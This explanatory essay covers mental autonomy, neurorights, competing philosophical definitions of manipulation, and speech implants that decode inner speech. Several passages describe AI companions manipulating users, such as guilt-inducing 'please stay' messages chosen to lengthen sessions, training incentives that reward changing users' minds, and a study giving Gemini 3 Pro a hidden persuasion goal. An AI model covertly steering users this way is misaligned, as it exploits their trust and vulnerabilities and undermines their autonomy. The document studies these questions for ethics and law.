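# Protecting mental autonomy from AI systems with neural or intimate access

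## Rights over one's own mind, and two kinds of access to it

Mental autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, desires and decisions through their own thinking. AI systems can now affect that process by two routes. For example, if a person in a low mood wears an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, software can estimate their mood from the recording. An AI companion, a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support, needs no sensor because the person types that they feel awful and probably explains why.

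Both kinds of access, neural and intimate, already occur. In *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe*, Blasi Casagran (2025) cites reports that Chinese factories required workers to wear helmets with EEG sensors that monitored their attention and emotional states. In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) writes that people now confess to chatbots and AI companions what they would once have kept for a diary. Lawyers and philosophers have spent about twenty-five years working out what rights people have over their own minds, mostly thinking about devices like the helmets.

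### What each kind of access gives an AI system

Neural access is the ability to record or change nervous-system activity through a device. Recording collects information that the wearer never decided to give. Because the signal is continuous, software could also use it to pick a moment when the wearer is tired or distracted. Yuste and Goering (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, expected advertising algorithms to become considerably more powerful if they could draw on neural activity associated with states of attention. Still, the information reveals thoughts only indirectly. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, explain that functional brain imaging shows only how activation differs between mental tasks. Researchers infer from those differences what a person may be thinking.

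Brain stimulation can change people's attitudes directly, without giving them a new reason to change their minds. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which Holbrook and colleagues briefly suppressed part of participants' frontal cortex using transcranial magnetic stimulation, which alters brain activity with a magnetic field from outside the head. These participants then reacted more favourably to criticism of their country than people who received no stimulation.

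Intimate access is the influence a system gains from a user's attachment, trust and disclosures. It often yields richer information than a brain signal does. An EEG recording might suggest that someone is sad, while a chat log can also reveal why, such as a sister who stopped calling. The system can also reach people when they want company, since that is when they tend to open a companion app. Trust has no real counterpart in neural access. An electrode works the same whether or not its wearer likes it, whereas a companion's advice carries weight because the user regards it as coming from a friend. Unlike neural access, intimate access has no direct effect on the brain. A companion can affect a user only through words, sounds or images that the user perceives, which leaves room for deliberation, the conscious weighing of reasons before believing or acting. The problem of manipulation is to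 determine when a system wrongly bypasses that deliberation.

In practice, the two kinds of access can be combined. A company could feed readings from a neural headset into an AI companion, which would then have an estimate of the user's mood along with their life story and trust.

### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty is the claimed right to decide what affects one's own mind. From the start, it has included both the freedom to use mind-altering technology and the freedom to refuse it. The term took hold in the early 2000s through two American writers, the lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia.

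*Forced Sanity* (Boire, 2003) argues against letting the state medicate a defendant against his will before trial. It is an excerpt from a brief submitted to the US Supreme Court in *Sell v. United States* by Boire's organisation, the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, whose stated aims include autonomy over one's own brain chemistry. *Neuroethical Considerations* (Sententia, 2004) focuses more on using technology than on refusing it, and presents cognitive liberty as a tool for "assessing and encouraging" technologies that improve human cognition. It also gives the idea its best-known justification, that control over one's own consciousness underlies nearly every other freedom. Sententia worried mainly about government, and she read the First Amendment to the US Constitution as barring the state from forcibly manipulating its citizens' mental states.

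The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz gave the idea a fuller legal form in 2013, under the name "mental self-determination". Ienca and Andorno report three dimensions in his account: the liberty to change one's mind and to choose the means of doing so, protection against interventions by others, and an obligation to promote cognitive liberty. The obligation goes beyond Boire's and Sententia's concern with an overbearing state, because a government could interfere with nobody's mind and still fail to promote cognitive liberty.

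Nita Farahany, an American legal scholar, widened the concept again in her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*. She defines cognitive liberty as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including freedom of thought, mental privacy and the right to access and alter one's own mind. She presents it as a principle for the digital age, with neurotechnology as one application. She accepts that society may limit it when exercising it harms others seriously enough.

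That last concession is hard to avoid because the two sides of the right can conflict. A ban on mood-altering headsets would protect an employee whose manager pressed her to wear one, but it would also deny a headset to her neighbour, who had thought about it and wanted one.

### Two lists of neurorights

Neurorights are proposed rights that protect the brain and mind. In *On Neurorights*, Ienca (2021) dates the word to April 2017, when he and Roberto Andorno used it in an article that accompanied their longer legal analysis, which proposed four rights.

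Their version of cognitive liberty is narrower than Bublitz's. They accept that the idea has two sides but work only with the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. They argue that this right is not enough, because a device may extract information or alter a mood without the person noticing, so the person has no chance to refuse. The other three rights are meant to cover such cases.

Mental privacy is protection against others learning one's mental states without permission. Ienca and Andorno apply it to brain information that a "neurodevice" records and that then circulates digitally. They single out this information because people ordinarily filter what they disclose, and brain signals bypass that filter. The signals can also reveal a person's identity. Researchers at Binghamton University recorded the brain responses of 45 volunteers to 75 acronyms, such as FBI and DVD, and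 a computer could then identify the volunteers with 94 per cent accuracy.

Mental integrity is protection against others altering one's mental states without permission. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already names it, in Article 3, but Ienca and Andorno think the Charter treats it too much as a matter of mental health. In their version, an action threatens mental integrity only if it meets three conditions together:

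- it involves direct access to neural signals and manipulation of them;
- the person has not given informed consent;
- physical or psychological harm results.

They have in mind things like "brain-hacking", in which a criminal interferes with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns nervous-system signals into commands, text or other output. For instance, the criminal might take over an electric wheelchair that its user steers with a BCI.

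The right to psychological continuity protects a person's sense of remaining the same person over time. The concern came partly from medicine, where some patients with deep-brain stimulation, which delivers electrical impulses through implanted electrodes, have reported not feeling like themselves. In one study that Ienca and Andorno cite, more than half of the patients did. An attacker could violate this right without causing harm, for example by secretly changing the emotions of someone with an implant. Ienca and Andorno also apply it to subliminal advertising, which steers a person's preferences without their consciously registering the stimulus.

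The second list began later the same year with an article in *Nature* by 25 researchers, coordinated by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering. The group set out four areas of concern (privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias) and called for new clauses in international treaties. By 2021 the concerns had become five rights, which Yuste, Genser and Herrmann proposed as an agenda for the United Nations in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*. Yuste keeps the same five in *NeuroRights* (2025).

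| What is at stake | Ienca and Andorno | Yuste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Cognitive liberty: refusal of coercive neurotechnology | Agency: freedom of thought and free will in choosing one's actions |
| Others' knowledge of the mind | Mental privacy: control over brain information from devices | Mental privacy: protection of thoughts against disclosure |
| Alteration of the mind | Mental integrity: no unauthorised, harmful manipulation of neural signals | Part of the right to identity |
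| Remaining oneself | Psychological continuity, with no requirement of harm | Identity: control over one's physical and mental integrity |
| Distribution of benefits | No separate right | Fair access to mental augmentation |
| Discrimination | No separate right | Protection from algorithmic bias |

Both lists cover privacy and the self, but they come from different kinds of documents. Ienca, whose own list is one of those compared, observes that the *Nature* article moved the discussion from legal analysis to policy advocacy and did not specify the meaning and limits of its rights. The two extra rights in Yuste's list also protect something other than a mind's freedom from intrusion. For example, a hiring algorithm that misreads brain data could treat an applicant unfairly even if she had agreed to the recording.

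Neither list has much on an adult's freedom to use neurotechnology, which Sententia had stressed. Fair access concerns how society shares the benefits, so it would not stop a government from restricting a device for everybody. Yuste and Goering wanted limits on augmentation. They also wanted strict regulation of the trade in neural data, modelled on laws against selling organs, so that people could not easily sell their data or be paid to have neural activity written into their brains. More recent definitions include the freedom to use neurotechnology. *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of legal reforms in the global south, describes cognitive liberty as including both use and refusal, and warns against treating the four-part scheme as closed.

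### Freedom of thought

The rights above are all proposals or new readings of older rights. Freedom of thought is already in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds 173 countries by Yuste and colleagues' count. The article's first paragraph protects it alongside freedom of conscience and religion, and the second forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to adopt a belief of their choice.

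Freedom of thought and conscience is protected absolutely, which is rare in human rights law. Ienca reports that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has stated that it "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on this freedom. The committee distinguishes having a belief from manifesting it. A state may have good reason to regulate a religious procession that blocks a road, but it has no comparable reason to regulate a belief that nobody has voiced or acted on. Lawyers call this inner realm the *forum internum*, and Blasi Casagran notes that even national security cannot justify an intrusion into it.

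Ienca and Andorno treat mental privacy as a relative right, as most rights are, meaning the state may restrict it for a sufficiently weighty purpose. They see a prima facie case for letting courts order brain scans of people reasonably suspected of serious crimes, much as courts already order genetic tests. They leave open whether such a scan would amount to forced self-incrimination. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, would allow no such order and wants the skull to be "a domain of absolute privacy".

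A relative right can be defined broadly, because a court that finds an interference can still ask whether it was justified. Any interference with an absolute right is unlawful, so the dispute is over what counts as an interference. All communication affects thought, and teachers, preachers, advertisers and friends change what people believe every day, often on purpose. If any influence on thought counted as an interference, Article 18 would forbid all communication.

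Some scholars therefore prefer a narrow scope, which keeps the absolute protection credible but leaves most subtle influence to weaker rights such as privacy and mental integrity. Others want a broad scope that covers many technologies affecting thoughts, memories and perhaps emotions, but they must then explain why it excludes ordinary persuasion. Courts have given little guidance. Blasi Casagran attributes this partly to the fact that direct intrusion into thoughts used to be impossible, and she suspects that the gap in protection lies in a failure to recognise intrusions. AI companions are hard to classify under either scope because they do not obviously coerce a user who chooses to open the app every evening.

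### Rights written for devices

Ienca and Andorno concentrated on devices because, they argued, advanced neurotechnology allows a much higher degree of access to minds and manipulation of them than older methods do. They knew that interrogation, lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis had threatened minds long before brain implants existed. But interrogators and polygraph operators infer mental states from signs such as speech, behaviour and pulse, with poor accuracy, and drugs and hypnosis are imprecise ways to change anyone's mind in a chosen direction. Because the argument is about degree, it weakens to the extent that a system working only with words becomes good at inferring mental states and changing them.

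A companion chatbot mostly falls outside the four rights as they were worded in 2017. Mental integrity doesn't apply, however much harm the chatbot does, because the right's first condition is direct access to neural signals. Mental privacy doesn't apply either, because no neurodevice has recorded anything. Cognitive liberty, as a right to refuse coercion, barely applies to an app that the user downloaded. Psychological continuity comes closest, because it doesn't require harm and the paper's example of subliminal advertising involves influence on people with no device attached to their heads. Even so, the paper's summary of the right ties it to alteration "through the use of invasive or non-invasive neurotechnology".

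Later restatements are broader. In Ienca's 2021 account, mental privacy also covers mental information inferred from "proxy data", and *Neurorights* likewise includes inference. That wording could cover a company that estimated a user's loneliness from her messages. The advocates of the other list have been less consistent. Yuste and Goering wrote that their concerns "also apply to AI", and pointed to research in which typing patterns helped to reveal Parkinson's disease without any brain recording. Four years later, Yuste and colleagues described mental privacy and human agency as challenges that only neurotechnology presents. Yet in the version of the list in the Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights*, the right to free will protects against unknown manipulation by "external technologies". Those include chatbots, although the word "unknown" might exclude influence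 that the user has noticed.

Radsch applies freedom of thought to chatbots, arguing that it already includes protection against cognitive manipulation. This settles by definition the question of scope that makes Article 18 difficult. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* (2026) argues instead that existing terms, including neurorights and cognitive liberty, do not cover the gradual effects of chatbots and social media. Some of those terms protect the brain, some protect outcomes such as mental health, and others protect the contents of the mind or a person's consent to a source. The centre proposes to protect the processes of attention, judgement and emotional regulation, under the name "cognitive integrity". An influence would be compatible with cognitive integrity if people could in principle notice it, evaluate it against their own goals and contest it, and if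 the system did not exploit their cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass deliberation.

Another obstacle is that private companies run AI companions. Boire and Sententia conceived of cognitive liberty as a protection against the state, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that the rights in the EU Charter do not bind private companies directly. Legislators would have to turn these rights into rules for companies, and there is disagreement over whether that requires new rights or better use of existing ones.

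A right to mental integrity that covers influence from AI companions must also allow for what people want from them. A widower who talks to a chatbot at night because it comforts him is asking it to change his state of mind, and the freedom to use such technology is half of cognitive liberty. The 2017 test for mental integrity could exclude his conversations because no device touched his neurons. If that condition is dropped, the law needs another way to distinguish the comfort he sought from influence he would have refused.

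## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A widower who asks a chatbot for comfort agrees to some influence on his mind, but not to every influence that the conversation makes possible. The kind he could fairly resent is usually called manipulation, meaning wrongful influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. A person persuades rationally by offering reasons that someone else can weigh, and coerces by leaving someone only one acceptable option, as a robber does with a gun. Many forms of influence fall between these two and are harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) lists ten of them, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and the threat to withdraw a friendship. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common, and some doubt that they have anything in common.

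They also disagree about whether manipulation is wrong by definition. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), prefers to define manipulation before judging it, since someone who manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk might be acting well. Under a definition like his, proof that an app manipulates its users would not be enough to show that it wrongs them.

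### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer an influential definition for digital technology. To manipulate people, they argue, is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by examining their own decision. Some of these weaknesses are nearly universal, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, while others belong to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when young users felt stressed, useless or a failure. (Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements.)

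Covertness matters on this account because people can adjust for an influence they know about. Someone who realises that a shop plays slow music to keep customers browsing can decide to leave anyway.

But some manipulation happens in plain view. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He wants her to feel guilty, and she does, so she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Mike isn't trying to hide anything.

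Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under the definition, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, no manipulation took place, and the natural policy would be to educate buyers rather than restrain salesmen. This objection seems weaker if Susser and colleagues can call the ploy attempted manipulation, which a law could also forbid.

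An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. Suppose a woman asks her phone's assistant to help her keep in touch with her sister, and on Sunday evenings the software moves her sister's number to the top of her contacts. She calls more often, as she had hoped, without noticing the change. It works because people tend to choose whatever comes first. Susser and colleagues could reply that the change makes up for a weakness, her forgetfulness, instead of exploiting one. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes manipulation depend mostly on whether an influence exploits a weakness, and very little on whether it is hidden.

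Some AI researchers now identify manipulation by its hidden goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see. This definition fits a chatbot whose plain words serve a hidden commercial purpose. It would exclude another of Klenk's cases, in which a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

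### Influence that bypasses reflection

Sunstein counts words or actions as manipulative when they do not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to think a choice over. The definition comes from the abstract of an earlier paper, which The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* reproduces. It can cover Mike, because by Sunday evening he is wearing Janice down with his line without telling her anything new.

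Much depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty for any account that defines manipulation as bypassing reason. If bypassing reason means that deliberation plays no part at all, only things like hypnosis and subliminal messages, as popularly imagined, qualify, and none of the ten everyday tactics do. If it means any influence that is not strictly rational, even dressing smartly for a job interview counts as manipulation.

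Emotional appeals are hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. A doctor who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung may tell him nothing new, since he has read the warnings on the packet. But fear is a fitting response to lung disease, and it may help him take seriously a reason he already had. Sunstein wants a definition of manipulation to sort out cases such as graphic cigarette warnings and a father who urges his adult child to visit by mentioning that he spent years raising the child and may not live much longer. The father is giving a reason and also using guilt. To judge whether he has appealed enough to his child's reflection, we need a view of how much reflection the decision to visit calls for.

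The word "bypass" can also mislead. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose account the encyclopedia describes, argues that manipulators make use of a person's reasoning. They interfere with her efforts to respond to reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for a wrong reason. For example, someone using a companion chatbot may deliberate carefully about whether to log off, but start from the false belief that the chatbot will suffer if she does.

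### Faulty attitudes and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to the choice. By this definition, a doctor who uses a photograph to frighten a smoker isn't manipulating them, because the smoker has good reason to be afraid.

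Whether Mike manipulated his daughter Janice depends on whose standards apply. Noggle held in 1996 that manipulation means inducing an attitude that the influencer regards as faulty. By that standard Mike did not manipulate her, because in Barnhill's example he sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. He probably did if manipulation means inducing an attitude that really is faulty, since a trip to New York is a poor reason for extreme guilt. This objective standard is easier to apply to chatbots, because nobody has to establish what the software regards as fitting.

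Other tactics produce no faulty attitude. When a teenager nags his mother for a new phone, she correctly believes that he will keep nagging until she buys it. Some philosophers explain such cases as pressure that stops short of coercion. In an early example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it, but she agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. According to Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that no rational person could be expected to resist them.

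Pressure explains the nagging and perhaps Mike too, but it leaves out trickery such as Iago's, which puts very little pressure on Othello. Pressure can also be innocent. A man who tells his brother "I'll be hurt if you miss the wedding" is pressuring him, but the hurt would be real and the brother ought to know about it. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

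In 2025, Noggle tried to explain both trickery and pressure with a single account. In his "Mistake Account", manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty attitude or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. The mother who buys the phone while thinking that she shouldn't has made the second kind of mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account of pressure probably won't convince everyone. Buying the phone might not be a mistake, since the mother might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the money.

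### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal moves attention from the victim to how the influencer chose the method. In his formal version, someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

- they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

He first called this "careless" influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) changes the word to "indifferent", because a skilled manipulator may plan with great care. It also replaces the influencer's intention with the function of the influence. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designer intended. YouTube's "watch next" feature selects videos for engagement, regardless of whether they show viewers a reason to watch.

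On this account, even giving people good arguments can count as manipulation. Klenk discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound reasons only because she has worked out that doing so wins elections. She would switch to smears if they won more support. Klenk thinks she is manipulating her voters, even if none of them ends up with a false belief or feels pressured.

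Klenk's indifference view counts a great deal of harmless influence as manipulation. The assistant that moved the sister's number chose a screen position that would lead to more calls, but the position does not show the user any reason to call. Klenk can accept this result because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He also calls parents manipulative when they steer small children by whatever works, and suspects that they are often right to do it. He admits that the indifference view needs to avoid labelling generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

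Since every test has its counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that acts count as manipulation because they resemble typical cases, with no sharp boundary. Sophie Gibert thinks the definition matters less than people assume, because manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, it matters whether people have a right to mental integrity that a chatbot could infringe, and a theory of manipulation would not establish that right. Sunstein warns in *Manipulation* that a general legal right against manipulation could be vague and overbroad, so he thinks lawmakers should begin with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that cost people money.

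### When the influencer may have no intentions

Most of these definitions assume that somebody means to influence somebody else. Suppose a company lets an algorithm try thousands of farewell messages and keep whichever ones hold users longest. The algorithm could settle on guilt-inducing messages that no employee wrote or approved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. One could say that manipulation does not require intention, that the algorithm manipulates nobody, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care. Similarly, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks one person can manipulate another by aiming at a result and being reckless about how to get it.

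*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and defines all four so that researchers could in principle look for them in software.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing the training process as a diagram of causes and effects and checking for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. The path is short for a companion trained to prolong conversations, because a user who feels guilty about leaving stays longer. Developers can also create an incentive by accident when they train a language model on human ratings, because an authoritative tone may earn high ratings even when the answer is wrong. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation,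 because the system may never learn to act on it. A model can also produce manipulative text without an incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they still hold designers responsible. One way to look for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If a companion AI switched to flattery when guilt stopped working on users, that would suggest a pattern aimed at keeping them. A single plaintive message, produced while the system was trying responses at random, would not suggest such a pattern. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include such accidents.

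Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Users may know that they are talking to software but not what its developers trained it to achieve, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Surveys are unreliable because asking people whether an app influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. That rule implies that Mike coerced Janice by complaining for a weekend, which seems too strong.

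To measure harm, researchers need a baseline. They could estimate how the user would have changed without the system, but that might mean using no app or using a rival's, and people's views can change for the worse without software. A stricter approach would treat all intentional influence as manipulative. A program that arranges maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding would then count as manipulative, even if the pupil had asked for it.

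Developers have begun to run such measurements on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health, then discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the number of manipulative cues in its messages did not consistently predict how much people changed, so counting those cues is a poor guide to a chatbot's effect. The researchers acknowledge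 that their measure of effect also includes people who changed their minds in response to good arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that manipulation always harms the process, even if it fails or leaves the target better off, because it does not respect people's autonomy in deliberating. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes significant harm a condition of its ban. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology takes away people's autonomy needs to test that claim. Someone using an AI companion might stay ten minutes longer because of a guilt trip and still run her life by her own values, but whether she would after a year of guilt trips is an empirical question.

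### Does the route into the mind matter?

A single definition of manipulation could apply to both a sentence and an electrode. Christoph Bublitz, who gave cognitive liberty its legal form as mental self-determination, and the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel think that direct interventions in the brain need a stronger justification than indirect ones. Indirect interventions, such as a speech, pass through perception and thought, while direct ones, such as a drug or a magnetic pulse, act on the brain without doing so. According to Douglas and Forsberg (2021), the right that Bublitz and Merkel propose would protect people against severe interferences with the mind by the state or anyone else.

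Their case, as the philosopher Neil Levy summarizes it, is that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, so the resulting states are less under the person's control and reflect less of who the person is. For example, in the magnetic stimulation experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, a participant who became more tolerant of criticism of her country after a pulse had no argument for the change that she could go back and check.

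Levy replies with the parity principle, which says that the means of intervening in a mind are morally irrelevant and only the effect on the person matters. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (Levy, 2007), he supports this with the idea that mental states can extend beyond the skull. If a patient with a failing memory relies on a notebook, the notebook may be part of his mind, and tearing out its pages could be as bad as erasing the memories from his brain. Many people will not accept that a notebook can be part of someone's mind, but they can still accept a weaker version of parity, that whatever makes a brain intervention objectionable, such as deceit or loss of control, is just as objectionable when words cause it.

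Levy and his opponents, Bublitz and Merkel, disagree less than they seem to, because loss of control is itself an effect on the person. Levy can agree that most direct interventions are worse for that reason and still deny that the route matters in itself. The disagreement would be clear only in a case where hearing a sentence and receiving a pulse of brain stimulation would leave someone with the same attitude and the same control over it. Bublitz and Merkel could still object that she took part in forming her attitude only when she heard the sentence. Such cases must be rare, since people can usually answer, doubt or ignore what they hear. Their rarity gives lawmakers a practical reason to be stricter about brain devices, even if Levy is right in principle.

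Thomas Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues for a right against mental interference. He bases it partly on cases in which influence seems wrong and partly on self-ownership, since people who own themselves also own their minds. The right protects people against some changes to their mental states produced by processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Changing people's brains without their consent is the clearest violation, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards in computer games, which condition players much as a slot machine does. He thus concedes to Levy that direct and indirect influence can violate the same right, but unlike Levy, he holds that the process is part of what makes the influence wrong. The Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026), in its announcement of the book, presents mental interference as a separate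 category from manipulation, coercion and persuasion.

In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares two ways governments could try to improve citizens' moral behaviour. External methods use cues and signals to push people towards good conduct, while internal methods alter how the brain processes moral information. Danaher argues that internal methods might be better on grounds of political legitimacy, which does not require him to claim that they are better for the individual. His argument is still a reason to doubt any general rule that influence from outside the brain is the lesser threat.

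### "Please stay"

One small request shows where the tests give different results. Maya wants to end a conversation at eleven at night because she starts work at six. The four versions below differ in what happens next.

- She is at a friend's flat. He tells her that he has had a terrible week and says "please stay".
- She is closing a companion app, and it displays "please stay" because the company found that this message prolongs sessions. Some real apps respond to goodbyes in a similar way.
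- She is also wearing an EEG headset, and the app holds the message back until the recording suggests that she is tired.
- There is no message. A device stimulates her brain, and her wish to leave weakens.

The headset and the stimulator are imaginary, but they help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the timing and the route.

| Test | Friend | Scripted message | Message timed by brain reading | Stimulation |
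|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No, unless he conceals his motive | Yes, if she doesn't know why it appears and it plays on a weakness such as guilt | Yes, if she doesn't know about the timing | Yes, if she doesn't know about it |
| Too little appeal to reflection | No, she can weigh his bad week | Arguable, since she can consider the request but there is little behind it | More likely, because she is less able to reflect | Yes, she has nothing to consider |
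| Faulty belief, desire or emotion | No, if her sympathy fits his need | Yes, if she feels guilty about abandoning something that cannot be lonely | Yes, and tiredness may exaggerate the guilt | Yes, if her wish no longer fits her reasons for leaving |
| Pressure short of coercion | A little, and more if he sulks | Depends on her attachment | Same pressure, but harder to resist | None |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | No, if he wants her to understand why he is asking | Yes, the company chose it for session length | Yes | Yes |

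The friend passes the tests if his week really was terrible and he isn't exploiting Maya's inability to refuse. Although he is human, he starts to fail them too if he has invented the terrible week, or if he says the same thing every night because he knows she can't refuse.

If the app disclosed that the company uses "please stay" to lengthen sessions, the influence would no longer be hidden, and Susser and colleagues would have little ground for calling it successful manipulation. Klenk's verdict would stay the same, because the company would still have chosen the message for its effect. Anyone who thinks disclosure solves the problem is relying, perhaps unknowingly, on the hidden-influence test.

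The brain reading helps the app find a moment when Maya is vulnerable, but the app could also look for slower replies and more typing errors, or wait until midnight. If exploiting her tiredness is wrong, it's wrong with or without the headset. The headset also raises a separate issue of mental privacy.

Stimulation is the most invasive version, yet it involves no pressure. Maya could leave without penalty, but she no longer wants to. If the device notified her of what it was doing and she could not switch it off, the influence would not be hidden either, and "manipulation" would start to seem too mild for something close to physical force. Her consent, including consent given in advance, as with some medical implants, would change this judgment.

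Suppose the timed message and the stimulation keep Maya up equally late and leave her equally able to change her mind. Levy would judge them alike. Bublitz and Merkel could reply that Maya at least heard a request and responded to it. Douglas's judgment would depend on whether her response was sensitive to reasons. Someone could partly test this by varying her reasons. If the message kept her up just as often before a six o'clock shift as before a day off, her reasons for leaving would seem to make no difference to its effect, and it would matter much less that the message reached her as words.

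## A speech implant that can pick up unspoken words

Some people with paralysis have a speech brain-computer interface (BCI), an implant that records brain signals while they try to talk and converts them into text or a synthetic voice. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an implant could also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Users and researchers had worried that it might, but some users might welcome it because trying to speak with paralysed muscles is tiring.

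### Decoding imagined sentences

The study had four participants. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control, and one had had a brainstem stroke. Three could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand their speech. The other, a 33-year-old man on a ventilator, could move only his eyes. Surgeons had placed small grids of 64 electrodes in each participant's motor cortex, which controls movement, including in areas involved in speech.

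The researchers started with seven short words, which participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read. Random guessing would identify the right word 14.3 per cent of the time. For participant T12, a 68-year-old woman, software identified 72.6 per cent of imagined words and 97.9 per cent of those she tried to say aloud. Imagining a word produced much the same pattern of neural activity as trying to say it, only weaker.

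Decoding whole sentences took several steps:

1. A sentence appeared on a screen and the participant imagined saying it. One man imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated how probable each of 39 speech sounds was, along with silence.
3. A language model, which estimates how likely words are to occur together, helped find the most probable sentence.
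4. The system displayed the sentence and read it aloud.

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates for the three participants were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. The error rate is the number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the text, as a share of the words in the original sentence. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26 and 54 per cent. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it, because it took less effort and looked more natural.

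A decoder trained only on attempted speech still did better than chance on imagined sentences. An ordinary speech implant could therefore pick up some inner speech, even if no one designed it to and the user never chose to have that speech decoded.

### What leaked when nobody was trying to speak

In those tests, the participants wanted the system to understand them. The researchers also gave them tasks that people often do by talking to themselves, but did not tell them to use words.

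T12 memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. Before she moved, software could predict the direction in each position better than chance. It could not when she saw only one arrow or when she memorised a line drawing, although these tasks also involved planning hand movements. She had probably been repeating something like "up, right, up" in her head. The predictions were better when the researchers asked her to memorise the arrows in words than when she memorised them as a picture. A second participant showed a weaker effect.

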